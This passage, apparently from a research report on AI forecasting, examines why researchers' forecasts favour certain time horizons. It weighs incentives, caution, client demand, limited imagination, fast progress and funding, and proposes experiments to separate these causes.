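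*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used incentives to get careful forecasts about the next century. Many people will make long-range forecasts under the right conditions, but the tournament had no unpaid group for comparison, and about half of the experts dropped out despite the incentives.

### Academic careers

Academic incentives could favour either short or long horizons. A researcher with a three-year grant needs results before it ends, and a forecast about 2045 can't be shown to be right in time for the next job application. But the researcher can publish that forecast immediately, with no risk that it will be shown to be wrong by then. Armstrong and Sotala considered this motive as an explanation for the many predictions that AI was about twenty years away. Career pressure may therefore do more to discourage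 researchers from testing their forecasts than from making distant ones.

Reviewers might also dislike speculation. Sanchez and colleagues found that few influential papers on human-computer interaction discuss the future in depth. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the field judges research by what people could do with a technology, not by how rigorously the researchers think about the future. Their review covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers rejected papers about the distant future or researchers never wrote them. Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones would help settle this.

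Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a reason closer to caution. The leading journal on technology forecasting had published few broad studies of AI, which they thought might be because AI progress is so hard to measure. Their panel of specialists also rated research into the effectiveness of long-term forecasting as important but not very feasible. That rating would fit with caution holding researchers back, but a project can also seem infeasible because nobody will pay for the data it needs.

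Embarrassment over failed early predictions, such as Herbert Simon's, could influence researchers through either caution or incentives. A researcher who concludes from these failures that AI is hard to predict is being cautious. Another may trust her forecast but keep it to herself because she fears ridicule, which is an incentive.

Thousands of researchers gave dates decades ahead in Grace's surveys, which reported combined answers. Only about one in ten of the NeurIPS impact statements, which appeared under their authors' names, gave any idea of timing. Researchers may avoid giving dates under their own names for fear of embarrassment, but the difference could also arise because the surveys asked for dates and the conference did not.

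### What clients ask for

Forecasters who work for clients have to answer their clients' questions. Military planners, whose weapons programmes can take two decades, often look much further ahead than businesses do. Both groups want to know about technology, so the difference suggests that forecast horizons depend partly on how long the client's decisions take to carry out. But armies and businesses differ in many other ways, which could also affect how far ahead they look.

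Clients do not always get forecasts as early as they need them. Page and Clemen note that large organisations need reliable probabilities well in advance because they take time to make and act on decisions. Yet long-term markets, which Page and Clemen define as those lasting more than a month, were much less common than shorter ones. Demand alone therefore cannot explain why so many market forecasts are short.

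A client may also request a short forecast out of caution. Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts of existential risk would be enormously valuable even if they improved only for the next one to five years. A client who accepts this argument and doubts that anyone can forecast further ahead has good reason to pay for short-range work. The forecaster would then be responding to an incentive created by the client's caution.

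### How far ahead people can picture

People may also avoid distant forecasts because the distant future is hard to imagine. In early 2004, 572 people from 24 countries completed an online survey about how they thought about the future. *Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007) reports that respondents could clearly imagine the next two to five years, but that the picture became much less clear around 10 to 20 years ahead. When they heard the word "future", the median respondent thought of a date ten years away. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) describes the ability to imagine the future as going "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

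The Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future* (2017) reports similar results from more than 2,800 American adults. Most thought about the coming month every day, but more than half rarely or never thought about the "far future".

Tonn and Conrad's respondents worried more about the medium and long term than about the near future, and most supported active planning for periods of more than 100 years. Difficulty picturing the future does not seem to have made them think it unimportant. Respondents who could imagine it more clearly also thought about it more often, but the correlation was only 0.29 and does not show which caused the other.

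These surveys are weak evidence about AI researchers. Tonn and Conrad sent the survey to their own contacts and asked them to pass it on, so the respondents were well educated and mostly American. The questions about thinking and worrying also concerned respondents' own lives rather than technology.

People often give a distant date for human-level AI but rarely describe the society that would follow. A limited imagination would explain this better than the other causes do. A researcher can put the date at 2047 by extending a trend in computing power, without imagining life in that year. Describing how people would earn a living then takes imagination as well as calculation.

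### A fast-moving field

Rapid progress can make a forecast out of date before publication. A researcher who saw Ajeya Cotra revise her January 2026 predictions by March might decide that a careful forecast for 2045 is not worth a year's work.

Slow publication harms short forecasts more than long ones. Grace's 2023 survey came out in a journal two years later, when a forecast about the end of 2024 would already have resolved but the forecast for 2047 was still open. Journal delays should therefore lead authors to choose distant dates, or lead short-range forecasters to publish elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, for example, releases its updates online several times a year.

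Rapid progress also shortens some forecast horizons, even when researchers are not being cautious and their incentives have not changed. Someone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 makes a short-range forecast because the event seems close. More forecasts like this would not mean that researchers had lost interest in the distant future.

### Funding and attention for distant AI

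Some of the best-known long-range work on AI exists because a philanthropic funder wanted it. Open Philanthropy published Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's estimates based on past failures, commissioned Mullins's study of old forecasts, and supported Tetlock's research. According to Muehlhauser, its staff also planned to keep making long-range forecasts about their own work so they could eventually learn how accurate the forecasts were.

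This suggests that incentives matter, since researchers produced detailed forecasts decades ahead when a funder supported the work. But the foundation may have hired people who already believed such forecasts were possible. The example also does not show how much long-range forecasting would exist without the foundation, or how its spending compares with what businesses and governments spend on short-range forecasts.

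Predictions of superintelligence get plenty of attention. *AI 2027* and the HLMI date from Grace's 2023 survey are both famous, and critics complain that talk of distant AI draws too much attention away from present harms. Publicity is an incentive, and it may reward a dramatic claim about superintelligence more than a careful prediction of next year's test scores.

Money and attention go mainly to a few subjects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2020 that past forecasts had most often been about some general form of machine intelligence. They thought people had made little effort to forecast other kinds of advanced AI that could transform society, or to estimate which kind was more likely. A general neglect of the distant future would not produce this pattern. Caution does not explain it well either, because the date of general machine intelligence is among the hardest things to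 forecast.

### Telling caution from incentives

To test whether incentives lead researchers to short forecasts, an experiment could offer every participant the same immediate fee and let each choose between a question about 2028 and one about 2046. If most still chose 2028, late rewards could not be the reason, and caution or difficulty in imagining the future would be more likely explanations. Paying for long-range forecasts and counting how many appear would not be a sufficient test, because a researcher who thinks forecasts about 2046 are worthless might still write one for $1,000.

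The organisers could publish a randomly chosen half of the forecasts anonymously and the rest with names. If anonymous participants chose 2046 much more often, fear for their reputations was probably holding the others back. The organisers should also ask for ranges, not only single dates. Cautious forecasters can express their doubts in a wide range, while those who mainly fear embarrassment should be more willing to commit themselves when they are anonymous.

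A conference could run an easier test by asking a random half of its authors to say when they expect their work to have effects. If most of them gave a period of years and hardly any of the others did, it would seem more likely that the NeurIPS statements omit time frames because of the instructions than because of caution.

Prediction markets could test the effect of money on real traders. Maresca warns that it may be hard to find comparable markets that do not pay interest, and Polymarket chose its eligible events itself. A platform could avoid this problem by opening many questions about AI in the 2030s and 2040s and randomly choosing which ones earn interest. It could get its first results within months by measuring how much people bet on each question.
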